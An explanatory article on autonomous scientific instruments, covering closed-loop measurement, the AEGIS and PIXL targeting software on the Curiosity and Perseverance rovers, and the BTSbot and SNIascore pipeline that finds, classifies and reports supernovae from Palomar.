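# Fully autonomous scientific instruments: their aims, what must be trusted, and where people should decide

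## What a fully autonomous instrument does, and why scientists want one

A fully autonomous scientific instrument is a microscope, telescope, spectrometer or other measuring device that receives a scientific objective, chooses what to measure, analyses the data and reports what it found, without anyone approving the steps in between. With most instruments, a trained operator inspects each image or spectrum as it arrives and decides where to look next. Researchers have moved some of those decisions into software on Mars rovers, robotic telescopes and electron microscopes, and by 2026 several groups had also connected language models to laboratory equipment. Instruments described as "autonomous" differ greatly in how much the software decides.

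### The cycle

A fully autonomous instrument starts with an objective, a statement of what it should look for. The objective can be a rule (photograph any pale rock above a certain size), a numerical score to maximise, or a sentence in plain language. The instrument takes a measurement, software analyses the data in light of the objective, and the result determines the next measurement. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. It repeats until a stopping condition is met, such as time running out or the remaining uncertainty dropping below a threshold. The system then produces a report.

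*Designing Intelligent Instruments* (2016) describes a simple version. Programmers give the instrument a mathematical model with adjustable parameters, and each setting of the parameters represents one hypothesis about the physical system. The instrument chooses a measurement, works out which hypotheses still fit the data, and repeats the process until it can describe the system within a tolerance the programmers set beforehand. If the system's true behaviour lies outside the model, the instrument cannot find it, however many measurements it takes.

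The choosing step usually relies on an acquisition function, a formula that scores every candidate measurement so that the instrument can take the highest-scoring one. The scores are often based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at each unmeasured point and the uncertainty of that prediction. They can favour points that look promising, points about which little is known, or a mixture. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a system for running a scanning electron microscope, uses both tools. It first selects a set of dissimilar regions of interest (parts of the sample marked out for closer measurement) and zooms into them. A Gaussian process trained on those images predicts how ambiguous each unvisited region would appear at the next magnification. The acquisition function then picks the next batch of regions, the new images update the model, and the procedure repeats one magnification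 higher.

### Automation and autonomy

An autonomous instrument chooses what to do next, whereas an automated one repeats a fixed script. Peter Ercius of Berkeley Lab describes an automation program in *A New Age of Electron Microscopy*, from NERSC, the supercomputing centre that processes the microscope's data. The program strings together instructions to focus, take an image, move the stage and repeat. It can map a large area from a grid of images with little human help. But in a plain grid scan, the fortieth image doesn't affect where the microscope takes the forty-first. An instrument that used the fortieth image to pick the next position would be autonomous in that one respect.

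Some systems are only partly autonomous. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, contrast a robot that dispenses liquids according to a person's list, without adapting, with an optimisation program that adapts but can only recommend experiments for a chemist to carry out by hand. They advise assessing the whole connected system, including the people.

Usage in the field is looser than this. *Automated and Autonomous Experiment in Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Kalinin, Ziatdinov and colleagues, 2021) calls an experiment "automated" when machine learning handles fast, specific tasks and people still make some of the decisions. Such an experiment may have a human in the loop, meaning that the instrument needs a person's decision before its next step. The paper keeps "fully autonomous" for experiments in which people set the prior parameters and software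 then runs the entire process. Some of the microscopes it calls automated therefore make a fair number of choices themselves.

It also matters which tasks are autonomous, because a rover can cross a crater field unaided without making any scientific choices. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025), on a proposed Moon rover, distinguishes driving autonomy from science autonomy, which means analysing raw data on board, making decisions from the analysis and choosing which data to send home first. The mission requires driving autonomy but, so far, not science autonomy.

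### Four questions to ask of any system

Some authors grade laboratories by level of autonomy. Xu and colleagues prefer a profile, because two platforms on the same level can differ in who checks the result. Their profile consists of four questions:

1. Who chooses the scientific objective?
2. Who chooses the next experiment or measurement?
3. Who handles physical execution and recovery from faults?
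4. Who determines whether the evidence supports the claim?

RoboChem, a flow-chemistry platform that the review covers, is typical in dividing the work between machine and researchers. It joins pumps and a light-driven reactor to an NMR spectrometer. Researchers set the objective and the range of conditions to search. An optimisation algorithm chooses the next reaction, and the machine carries it out using stock solutions that researchers have prepared. The spectrometer then automatically measures the yield, which is how much product the reaction has made. Researchers later isolate the product, which checks that measurement but does not establish that the chemistry is new. RoboChem can fairly be called autonomous when it optimises reactions, but the term is misleading for nearly all the surrounding work.

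The question about execution and recovery bears directly on the science. When an instrument records a weak signal, the sample may lack the property, the robot may have failed to deliver the reagent, or the measurement may be too noisy to tell. Xu and colleagues point out that all three can produce the same signal, so a program needs an independent physical reference, such as a balance reading, to distinguish them. If the program records a failed transfer as a negative result, it will steer the rest of the campaign away from conditions it never tested.

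The last question concerns confirmation, an independent measurement or analysis that tests a reported result. Xu and colleagues set a demanding standard, requiring new evidence that excludes the data that first suggested the claim. A search through many noisy measurements tends to select results that noise has made look better than they are, so the top result's original score cannot confirm it.

The profile also includes human work before, during and after a run. A group may report a week of unattended operation and leave out the months people spent building the apparatus or the days they spent cleaning up the data afterwards.

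### Why something has to choose

A microscope with a field of view one micrometre square must image a million fields to cover a sample one millimetre square. At one second per field, a complete survey takes 11.6 days without a pause. If each field also needed a one-minute spectrum, the survey would take almost two years, so a person or a machine has to choose which fields to measure.

Choosing fields at random does not help much when the target is rare. If 100 of the million fields contain a particular defect, visiting 10,000 fields at random takes just under three hours and finds one defect on average. Scanning quickly at low magnification and then studying the promising places closely can do far better, provided the defect leaves some trace at low magnification.

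An evenly spaced grid has the same weakness. Kalinin and colleagues give the example of a lead titanate film, where researchers want to know how small regions of differing electrical polarisation affect switching in the material. On a regular grid, the microscope would spend most of its time where that structure is trivial. Selective scanning can avoid a good deal of this work, at least in favourable cases, though the instrument cannot check the areas it skips. Xu and colleagues cite an X-ray microscopy test on a thin film in which an adaptive system called FAST needed less than 25% of a full scan. They add that the test shows efficient imaging but leaves open whether the chosen route would preserve rare or unexpected structures.

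### The aims

Speed is the aim researchers mention most readily. Kalinin and colleagues note that many electron-microscope modes produce an image in well under a second, while a person takes considerably longer to decide what to do with it. Scanning probe microscopes, which scan a surface with a fine tip, often need one to ten minutes per image, so the operator is less of a bottleneck. The volume of data is another reason to automate. According to NERSC, Ercius's group has a detector that can produce 700 gigabytes in 15 seconds. In *Mind the Gap*, Guinan, Salvador and colleagues (2025) estimate that an hour of modern microscopy can yield more data than a person could fully analyse in a lifetime. Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, cautions that the aim is to answer a question sooner, which collecting more data per hour may not achieve.

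Choosing measurements well can also limit damage to the sample. An electron beam alters the material it images, and some measurements require a much higher dose than others. Guinan and colleagues give a fairly low imaging dose as around 1,000 electrons per square ångström (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), compared with around 100,000 for electron energy-loss spectroscopy, which reveals chemistry from the energy that electrons lose in the material. Because spectroscopy takes about a hundred times the dose, it makes sense to take low-dose images first and collect spectra in only a few places. Argonne National Laboratory's *Using artificial intelligence, Argonne scientists develop self-driving microscopy technique* likewise presents sample protection as a benefit of scanning only the points of interest.

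The operator's judgement also affects the result. Users of scanning tunnelling microscopes call a tip "good" or "bad", but Kalinin and colleagues observe that they rarely attach a number to the verdict. Guinan and colleagues partly blame this "art" of operation for experiments that other laboratories struggle to reproduce. Software can apply the same criterion every time, which improves consistency and gives people a better chance of recording any bias. It does not remove bias, because people choose the acquisition function and the training data. For example, a detector trained on familiar shapes may miss an unfamiliar one in every run.

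A simpler benefit is that the instrument can run unattended. A normal microscope session ends when the booking runs out or the operator gets tired. The Engineer's *AI software enables complex microscopy to be automated* reported on Micropilot, a program from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg that learns which cells a researcher wants, searches for them in low-resolution images and starts a detailed recording when it finds one. In four nights without an operator, it reportedly detected 232 such cells.

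Autonomy saves time or money in other settings, but a space mission may be impossible without it. *Space AI* (2025) gives the example of OSIRIS-REx, the spacecraft that touched down briefly on the asteroid Bennu to collect a sample. Real-time control from Earth was impossible, so the craft had to guide itself and avoid hazards.

The remaining aim is to give non-specialists access to these instruments, and the case for it is the least settled. Kalinin and colleagues say that the vast majority of microscope operations need someone who knows both how to run the machine and what is worth looking at. *Owl-AuraID 1.0* (2026), a system that operates laboratory instruments, stores expert procedures as reusable skills, which could help newcomers run the machine. Knowing what is worth looking at is harder to store in this way, so a newcomer with an easy interface may just get a poor measurement more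 quickly.

### Language-model agents and hard limits

An acquisition function can only rank options that someone has already expressed as numbers, whereas a language-model agent takes instructions in words. The agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, with software tools it can call. On an instrument, those tools are the controls that move the stage, change the magnification or take an image. The agent calls one, reads the result and calls the next. Manufacturers often provide no open programming interface, so *Owl-AuraID 1.0* works through the manufacturer's on-screen software, much as a human operator would. The two approaches can be combined, with the agent turning a research goal into a procedure and a numerical method selecting the measurements within it.

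Plain-language instructions leave out details. "Heat gently" does not specify a temperature, so an agent has to supply one. Xu and colleagues warn that a model can invent a parameter that is not in the protocol, or issue a correctly formed command that is unsafe for the apparatus in its current state.

A fully autonomous instrument therefore needs hard limits, which are restrictions that separate software or hardware enforces and that the choosing program cannot override. One example is a switch that cuts the motor before a sample stage hits a lens. An instruction to the agent to be careful with the lens is not a hard limit, because the agent may misread or ignore it. Xu and colleagues ask that safety interlocks of this kind stay in force whenever a laboratory changes the model, the selection method or the site.

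A hard limit prevents certain accidents, but a laboratory also needs a decision record so that people can explain events afterwards. This is a log of what was chosen, by whom or by which program, and on what evidence. Kalinin wants the log to show what information the system had at the time, which action it selected, the settings the instrument actually used and the observation that followed. Another scientist should be able to retrace the experiment even if the model inside remains opaque.

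### What "fully autonomous" usually covers

In practice, "fully autonomous" often describes only one stage of the cycle. Novus Light, a trade publication, describes a commercial microscope workflow as completely autonomous "after the setup at the beginning of the experiment". During that set-up, a person defines what counts as a rare event, so much of the scientific judgement comes before the autonomous stage. In the 2021 definition from Kalinin and colleagues, people likewise fix the priors and software does the rest. In space missions too, according to *Space AI*, instruments that generate their own hypotheses remain beyond current operational practice, and closed loops are used for narrower, well-defined tasks.

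Software that chooses the next measurement may control only part of that choice. In earlier microscope workflows described by Kalinin, the software picks where to take the next spectrum, but people have already fixed the measurement's type, size and quality. His own controller also decides when to take an image and how fast to scan, and in a second test, when to correct for drift. He tested it on an existing dataset, not a live microscope, and assumed a cost for each action.

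Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 systems from chemistry, materials science, biology, microscopy and field science. They found reports of software or machinery acquiring the measurements in 25 and selecting the next experiment in 23. Interpretation, the stage on which a trustworthy report most depends, was reported as automated in only 16, with partial assistance in another six. These counts are rough and do not cover the whole field. The reviewers looked mainly for systems with feedback, which favours automated selection, and nobody has tested whether other readers would classify the systems the same way.

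## Mars rovers that choose their own laser targets

NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers carry software that picks rocks for a laser to hit, without anyone on Earth approving the choice. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the software, called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science). Scientists have used it routinely on Curiosity since May 2016 and on Perseverance since 2022. An earlier version chose targets for a camera on the Opportunity rover from 2010.

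### The hours after a drive

Controllers normally send Perseverance one set of commands per sol (a Martian day). If the commands include a drive, the rover stops at a place nobody has examined yet. Its navigation cameras photograph the new surroundings, but the team can act on those images only in the next set of commands, usually a sol later. Meanwhile, the rover may have hours of daylight and power left.

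The rover can spend some of that time on panoramas or pictures of the sky, which need no careful aiming. The laser instruments do need it, and a person or a computer program must first find a rock to target. ChemCam on Curiosity and its successor, SuperCam on Perseverance, use laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy (LIBS), which turns a speck of rock into glowing plasma and identifies the rock's elements from the light. According to Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, ChemCam's spot is typically less than a millimetre across, on a rock up to seven metres away.

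Before AEGIS, the Curiosity team sometimes had ChemCam fire its laser at an angle fixed in advance, without knowing what it would hit. Raymond Francis, who led the system's deployment on Curiosity, says in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) that about half of these shots hit soil. Soil measurements have some use, but the scientists mostly wanted to measure rock.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, argue that the value of a local decision depends on how long the opportunity lasts compared with how long help takes to arrive. At the end of a drive, for example, the rover may well leave the next sol and lose the chance to measure the rocks around it.

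### One run, from image to spectrum

JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* (2016) describes a run from 14 July 2016, Curiosity's 1,400th sol. The rover had just driven about 13 metres. The scientists had asked for bright outcrop, which is rock still attached to the ground where it formed, because the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose. AEGIS picked a pale patch, and ChemCam fired at a grid of nine points on it, finishing within 30 minutes of the navigation image.

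The run begins with that image, a stereo pair from which the software can also work out distances. An algorithm called Rockster then looks for the outlines of rocks. *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014) explains how it works. Rockster finds places where brightness changes sharply and links them into edges. Many of these edges come from things other than a rock's outline, such as the horizon or the texture on a rock's surface, so the algorithm cuts the edges into gently curving fragments and joins fragments whose ends lie close together.

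Rockster still has to find which edge fragments enclose an area. Tech Briefs compares this step to pouring water into the picture from its sides. The water cannot cross an edge, so any area completely surrounded by edges stays dry, and Rockster treats it as a possible rock. The method uses no knowledge of geology, so it can outline a small crater as if it were a rock. On Opportunity, it reduced what *Memory-Efficient Onboard Rock Segmentation* describes as "millions of pixels" to a few hundred outlines at most.

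AEGIS next calculates a set of features for each outline:

- brightness, as the average grey value of the pixels inside, along with how much they vary
- size, for instance the largest circle that fits inside the outline
- shape, including how elongated the rock is and how ragged its edge
- position, including distance from the rover

These are rough stand-ins for what a geologist would want to know. Brightness, for example, is a clue to a rock's minerals, but a shadow can make a pale rock look dark.

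Filters then remove candidates that the instrument could not measure properly, such as rocks beyond the laser's range or too small for the grid of laser points. The software ranks the rest with a weighted sum. In the design that Estlin and colleagues describe, the score of a candidate is

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

where each x is the value of one feature, each α is +1 or −1 depending on whether the scientists prefer high or low values, and each β is a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the feature matters.

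Suppose the scientists give brightness a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5, prefer high values of both, and measure both on a scale from 0 to 1. A small, bright rock with a brightness of 0.9 and a size of 0.2 scores 1.0. A larger, duller rock with a brightness of 0.6 and a size of 0.9 scores 1.05, so the laser targets that one. If the scientists prefer small rocks instead, the software subtracts the size term rather than adding it. The scores become 0.8 and 0.15, and the laser targets the small, bright rock.

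The team calls the full set of detection, filter and ranking settings a scene profile. Perseverance's default profile favours light-toned outcrop, because rock in place is usually paler than the loose material around it. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) report in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* that the team can change the profile with every set of commands, but that one good profile has worked for long periods and across varied terrain.

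Once AEGIS has chosen a target, it attaches a coordinate frame to the target's centre. The mast uses this fixed reference point to aim, either immediately or later in the plan. SuperCam's autofocus starts from the estimated distance to the target. The instrument photographs the rock, fires its laser at a series of points (typically 300 shots per target) and photographs the rock again to show where the laser hit. The team can add infrared measurements of the same points.

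All of this runs on a 133 MHz processor and uses at most 16 megabytes of memory. A full targeting run takes between 150 and 450 seconds, according to JPL, and the time grows with the number of rocks found. Estlin and colleagues report that processing a typical image took less than a second on a 2014-era desktop machine. They chose settings that reduce false detections, even though Rockster then misses more real rocks. That seems sensible when the laser will only target the top few candidates.

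AEGIS has another mode in which people choose the target and the software corrects the aim. Some mineral veins are less than five millimetres wide, so a pointing error of a fraction of a degree can miss them. The software takes a close-up through ChemCam's telescopic camera, finds the vein and adjusts the mast. Francis and Estlin reported in 2018 that it had improved the pointing in every run so far. But the team used this mode only twice in the first year.

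### How well it chooses

In Curiosity's first year with AEGIS, the software picked outcrop, the material the scientists most wanted, more than 93% of the time, whereas blind pointing would have hit it about 24% of the time. *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017) reports these figures for 2.5 kilometres of new terrain. The team had used AEGIS 54 times by then. If the percentage rests on about that many choices, AEGIS missed three or four times, and a few more or fewer misses would change the percentage noticeably.

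JPL reports a similar advantage over a longer period, sols 1343 to 2830, or roughly four years. AEGIS targeted the preferred rock more than 86% of the time, against less than 20% for blind pointing. Both rates were lower than in the shorter period, and the drop in the blind rate suggests that the preferred rock had become harder to hit by chance. AEGIS did about four times as well as blind pointing in both periods. If any rock or outcrop counts as a success, the four-year rates are over 90% for AEGIS and under 40% for blind pointing.

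These percentages measure only whether the software found what the scientists had described, so a pale outcrop of no interest counts as a success if the profile specified pale outcrop. The baseline for comparison is a laser fired at a preset angle, which is easy to beat. To compare AEGIS with a geologist, researchers would have to give scientists the same navigation images, let them choose targets without seeing the software's choice, and then judge both sets of targets by what the spectra revealed. None of the published rates comes from such a test.

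AEGIS also increased the amount of data, though sources disagree about how much. JPL's project page says ChemCam's average rose 25%, from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol, but those figures give a rise of 22%, and the page does not explain the difference. Yirka's article and *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) both give a rise from 256 to 327 per day, which is 28%. The two pairs of figures may cover different periods. Both compare the mission before and after the software arrived, so they would also reflect any other change in how the team used ChemCam.

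By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance, a little over one a week on each rover. The software matters most when a rover is covering ground quickly. Francis and colleagues describe an 83-sol stretch in which Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel, which left little time for targets that people had picked in advance. The team used AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans, and in 12 of them the software selected every laser target. SuperCam measured 112 targets over the whole stretch, half chosen by people and half by AEGIS.

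### Poor choices and useful finds

Perseverance's software sometimes chooses loose soil by mistake, mainly where there is little outcrop and the few loose rocks are small, dark or in shadow. Rockster may then outline a pale patch of soil between the rocks, and the default profile ranks pale targets highly. Rough-textured soil seems to make the mistake more likely because it has more edges to join up. The team still gets a valid soil measurement, which it sometimes requests deliberately, so the mistake usually does little harm.

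On a few occasions AEGIS has selected no targets. In one case Perseverance had picked its own path during a drive and stopped on a slope with the camera facing west and tilted upwards, so the sun was in the picture. Rockster found very few targets in the glare, and the filters rejected all of them because the distance estimates were too poor. The rover responded safely by not firing, but the team had to work out the cause. For the rest of that series of drives, they pointed the camera so that it would normally face away from the west.

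Some of the targets AEGIS chose have led to valuable findings. On Curiosity's sol 1612, one had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured. Another, on sol 1662, was unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. JPL says scientists followed up on both. On Perseverance's sol 910, a target gave the first detection in Jezero crater of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system, where hot water had moved through the rock.

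It is hard to know how much credit the software deserves for these, because the scientists might have picked the same rocks the next day if the rover had stayed. AEGIS clearly provides earlier results, though. NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap* points out that an early spectrum can alert the team to an odd composition before the rover moves on. Unremarkable results can also help. In one case, AEGIS data showed that the rocks at a stop lacked the chemistry the Perseverance team was looking for, and the rover drove on without spending time on a sample.

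The extra targets also fill gaps in the geochemical survey along the route. Francis and Estlin give the example of a site with three kinds of rock, where the team can concentrate on two if AEGIS has already measured the third. However, if AEGIS is set to favor pale outcrop, it will measure that outcrop more often than its share of the landscape, so the raw proportions among AEGIS targets do not represent the proportions on the ground.

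### Two layers of safety checks

SuperCam's laser is powerful enough to leave small pits in the titanium plate the team uses for calibration, so it must never hit the rover itself. The other main danger is sunlight, which could damage the instrument if it enters SuperCam's telescope at the wrong angle.

Perseverance's main flight software guards against both, whether people or AEGIS chose the target. It rejects a command to fire if the beam would pass through the rover or a safety margin around it. It also will not point SuperCam near the sun unless the focus is in a safe position, or move the focus while SuperCam is pointed near the sun. These are hard limits, as defined earlier, because AEGIS cannot override them.

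A refusal protects the rover but loses the measurement. AEGIS therefore runs its own checks while it is still choosing a target, and rejects any target in a danger zone. It calculates where the sun is and uses the actual positions of the arm and suspension to work out where the beam might strike the rover. These inner checks mostly save science time, and the outer ones remain in case the inner ones fail.

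According to Francis and colleagues and JPL's 2026 page, no AEGIS command on Perseverance has ever triggered the outer layer of checks. This is good evidence that the inner checks work, but it is no evidence about the outer ones, so confidence in those has to come from elsewhere, including tests on the ground.

A target that was safe when AEGIS selected it may become unsafe if the rover or its arm moves. Even a short drive changes the target's position relative to the rover, so the earlier calculations about the sun and the beam no longer apply. If the arm moves, it could end up between SuperCam and the rock. Just before the measurement, the software checks whether either has moved since the selection and cancels the target if so. This check matters on Perseverance because the rover can keep a target in memory while it sleeps and measure it later. Planners on Earth try not to schedule a movement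 in between, because the measurement would be lost.

The team also extended the software's authority in stages. On Curiosity, engineers installed AEGIS in October 2015 and at first let it process images and select targets without acting on them. After further checks, they let it point and fire ChemCam, and they released it to the scientists in May 2016. The rollout on Perseverance in 2022 was similar. AEGIS could select and photograph rocks from March, and it first used the laser in May, on two rocks in one sol.

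### An instrument that lingers on interesting points

PIXL, another instrument on Perseverance that makes choices, uses quite different evidence. It is an X-ray spectrometer on the end of the rover's arm that measures a rock's composition point by point. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes a common scan of 2,337 points over an area of 5 by 7 millimetres. PIXL spends 10 seconds on each point, and the scan takes about 10 hours, usually overnight.

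Measuring a point for longer gives a cleaner spectrum, but an extra 30 seconds at every point would add more than 19 hours. PIXL is therefore limited to 45 longer measurements in such a scan, just under 2% of the points. After each 10-second reading, the software checks whether the composition looks interesting, and if it does, PIXL measures the point for another 30 seconds. Random noise falls with the square root of the measuring time, so going from 10 seconds to 40 doubles the signal-to-noise ratio.

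The check is fast because it avoids a full chemical analysis. The software condenses the spectrum into 22 numbers, most of them tracking the strength of an element's signal after subtracting the background. It then compares this list, ψ, with a template list of weights, w, that the scientists prepared in advance. PIXL takes the longer measurement if

(w · ψ) / (|w| |ψ|) > β

The left side measures how closely the patterns in the two lists match, regardless of the overall signal strength. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no resemblance. The threshold β sets how close the match must be. The software can test up to 32 such rules at every point.

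The scientists derive most rules from earlier scans. They mark the points where a compound exceeded a chosen concentration, and a fitting program finds the weights that best separate those points from the rest. They then replay old Mars data through a copy of the flight software to see where a new rule would have triggered. When they tested the rules already on the rover this way, the simulator triggered long measurements in the same places as PIXL had. Lawson and colleagues report that the rules reliably pick out carbonates, phosphate minerals and spinels, a group of metal oxides.

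AEGIS chooses a rock by its appearance, before anyone knows what the rock contains. Its choice can be wrong in a way that only the spectrum reveals, and the spectrum does not affect the next choice unless scientists on Earth change the profile. PIXL uses the composition it measures to determine what to do next, within seconds. It has less freedom than AEGIS in another respect, because people have placed the arm and fixed the scan path, and the software mostly decides how long to stay at each point. It can find a carbonate grain where nobody expected one, but it gives a mineral that matches none of its rules the same 10 seconds as everything around it.

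### Who decides what

AEGIS divides the work covered by the previous section's four questions clearly between people and software. Scientists set the objective through the scene profile, and on most drives the rover alone chooses which rock to measure. The software also carries out the measurement and can abandon it if conditions have changed, but the team has to recover from anything more complicated, as it did when the sun was in the picture. The scientists interpret the spectra. They discuss AEGIS targets in the same meetings as their own and can compare the two directly, because SuperCam measures both with the same settings.

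*Space AI* calls this pattern conservative autonomy, in which the software chooses within bounds that people authorised beforehand. PIXL also fits this description, because the science team writes the rules, the software applies them overnight, and the team analyses the results. Xu and colleagues therefore credit PIXL with adaptive measurement on another planet, but treat any claim about what the rock reveals as a separate matter that the extra 30 seconds cannot settle.

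## A telescope network that finds, classifies and announces supernovae

Scientists still interpret every spectrum the Mars rovers collect. Astronomers at Palomar Observatory in California have automated that step for one common kind of supernova, and the software also publishes the result.

The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) is a survey camera on Palomar's 48-inch telescope. *The ZTF Bright Transient Survey* reports that the camera covers the northern sky every two or three nights. Software compares each new image with an older one and issues an alert wherever something has brightened or dimmed significantly. This produces more than 100,000 alerts a night, most of them from variable stars or image faults.

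The Bright Transient Survey team looks for transients, objects that appear and then fade, outside our own galaxy. Most are supernovae. The team aims to take a spectrum of every one that reaches magnitude 18.5 or brighter (lower magnitudes are brighter). Fixed filters reduce the night's alerts to about 50 new candidates, of which about seven are the bright transients the team wants. For years, people picked those out by eye, a job they call scanning. Northwestern University's *First supernova detected, confirmed, classified and shared by AI* (2023) puts the time spent scanning at about 2,200 hours over six years.

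Astronomers can spot a possible supernova in an image, but they need a spectrum to confirm it. The survey gets most of its spectra from the SED Machine, a robotic spectrograph on Palomar's 60-inch telescope.

### From detection to announcement in four days

ZTF first detected SN 2023tyk on 3 October 2023. On 5 October, a program called BTSbot selected it and requested a spectrum from the SED Machine, which then took one. Another program, SNIascore, classified the spectrum as a Type Ia supernova, the explosion of a white dwarf in a binary star system. On 7 October, the system posted the classification on the Transient Name Server, the International Astronomical Union's official register of new transients. *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot* (Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that no person took any action between the first detection and the public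 classification.

The last part of this chain had been running since April 2021. IPAC's *Machine learning helps astronomers classify dying stars* (2021) describes SN 2021ijb, which ZTF and another survey, ATLAS, had found nine days before it was classified. SNIascore classified it as Type Ia and reported it to the register about ten minutes after the SED Machine finished recording the supernova's spectrum. In *SNIascore*, Fremling, Hall and colleagues (2021) claimed full automation only from the spectroscopic observation onwards.

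Another group had already used software called AMPEL to request spectra of young supernovae automatically. The advance in 2023 was to connect every stage from the first image to the public report. By that December, more than a dozen other Type Ia supernovae had passed through both BTSbot and SNIascore.

### How BTSbot chooses a target

BTSbot is a neural network, a program that learns a task by adjusting its internal numbers to fit labelled examples. For each alert, it receives three small images of the same patch of sky: the new image, an older reference image and the difference between them. It also receives 25 numbers, including the object's current brightness, the time since its first alert and its distance from the nearest catalogued star or galaxy. The network uses these to compute a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the object probably is, or will become, a bright transient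 outside our galaxy.

The images and numbers give different clues. A supernova usually appears off-centre in a visible galaxy. An active galactic nucleus, a galaxy core that flickers as matter falls towards a black hole, appears at the centre. Some flaring stars in our own galaxy can be recognised by the crowd of other stars around them.

The team assembled 608,943 alerts from 19,558 objects and set aside a tenth of the objects for the final test. The collection contains 5,206 bright transients confirmed by their spectra, 8,824 objects that looked like transients but stayed too faint, and 1,126 known variable sources. The remaining 4,402 are candidates that people had looked at and passed over. Many of the labels were therefore a by-product of years of scanning.

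BTSbot performed markedly worse when the team trained it on a random selection of alerts from active galaxies that ZTF had observed for years. These galaxies now have long records of detections, but a random selection includes early alerts, which had hardly any. The team switched to the most recent 100 alerts from each galaxy, which look more like the ones BTSbot receives in use.

Under the rule that Rehemtulla and colleagues tested, BTSbot saves an object to the survey's catalogue and requests a spectrum once the object has at least two alerts that score 0.5 or more and have a magnitude of 19 or brighter. The request gets a higher priority if any alert reaches magnitude 18.5. After a few months of live use, the team introduced stricter rules so that BTSbot would need less supervision.

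Other software blocks requests for objects that already have a spectrum, a classification or a pending request. BTSbot's actions appear as comments on the web page where astronomers already examine candidates, giving them a partial record of its decisions. The astronomers can change a request before the telescope carries it out.

### How SNIascore classifies a spectrum

SNIascore determines only whether a spectrum is that of a Type Ia supernova. It divides each of the SED Machine's coarse spectra into 209 wavelength bins and removes the smooth overall slope, leaving the peaks and dips that distinguish one kind of supernova from another. A neural network designed for sequences then processes the bins and produces a score from 0 to 1.

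The program estimates the uncertainty in that score, σ, by repeating the calculation 100 times with different parts of the network randomly switched off and measuring the spread of the results. Fremling and colleagues trained the network on 3,523 SED Machine spectra and tested two sets of thresholds on other spectra from the survey. The false-positive rate is the share of spectra from other objects that the program misclassifies as Type Ia.

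| Threshold | Type Ia spectra identified | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| score above 0.6, σ below 0.3 | 90% in validation, 83% in the later test | about 0.5 to 0.6% |
| score above 0.8, σ below 0.275 | 86% in validation, 80% in the later test | none found |

The stricter setting produced no errors on the 525 spectra in the later test that were not from Type Ia supernovae, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. For public reports, the team began with an even stricter threshold of 0.9 and planned to lower it to 0.8.

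This false-positive rate is low enough partly because about 70% of the survey's bright transients are Type Ia. Among 1,000 spectra in that proportion, the looser setting would correctly identify about 630 Type Ia supernovae and mislabel about two other objects as Type Ia. In a search for something rare, the same rate would make a larger share of the identifications wrong.

SNIascore can also leave a spectrum unclassified. Fremling and colleagues stress that a score below the threshold normally means only that the spectrum does not support a confident Type Ia classification. The object may still be a Type Ia supernova whose spectrum was noisy or contaminated by light from its galaxy. In 2020, for example, the team could not recoat the 60-inch telescope's mirror, so less light reached the instrument. Noisy spectra tend to get low scores, so such a fault is more likely to leave extra work for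 people than to put a false result in the register.

### Results on the live sky

From December 2023 to May 2024, BTSbot selected 609 sources. Rehemtulla and colleagues report that 96% were real extragalactic transients, which leaves about 24 that were not. The 96% includes all such transients, even those too faint for the survey's main sample.

People did slightly better by the same measure. Over 41 nights in August and September 2023, they saved 266 sources to the main catalogue, four of which were not extragalactic transients, an error rate of 1.5%. They also requested spectra for 327 sources, 11 of which were not extragalactic transients.

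The live figure does not measure how many supernovae BTSbot missed. In the test on objects set aside beforehand, it found every bright transient. In a replay of those 41 nights in 2023, it found 98.7% and missed two. One lay close to the core of a very bright galaxy, and two bright stars overlapped the other's galaxy. People kept scanning candidates in parallel with BTSbot, so they had a chance to catch such misses.

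The claims about speed have become more modest. *BTSbot* (Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reported that an early version identified transients 7.4 hours sooner than people on average. The 2024 paper put the advantage at about an hour. In the replay, BTSbot was typically about 75 minutes slower than people to save a source and a day slower to request a spectrum. The comparison was somewhat unfair to BTSbot, because people could also see extra images from ZTF's partners, and the saving times covered only 65 sources. Even so, it suggests that BTSbot benefits the ordinary survey mainly by saving labour.

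### What a mistake costs

When BTSbot picks the wrong object, the SED Machine may take a spectrum of it. Fremling and colleagues say the instrument can observe several thousand transients a year. If that means 3,000, or about eight a night, 24 wasted spectra would take up about three nights of the five months. The loss may be smaller, because not every selection leads to an observation. The astronomers also welcome some objects that count as errors in the stricter tests. Of the 92 wrong selections in the test on objects set aside beforehand, 53 were real transients that never quite reached magnitude 18.5.

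A missed supernova can do more harm, because it fades and nobody can go back to observe its early stages. If BTSbot repeatedly missed supernovae near bright galaxy cores, the survey would undercount them, which would distort studies of where supernovae occur.

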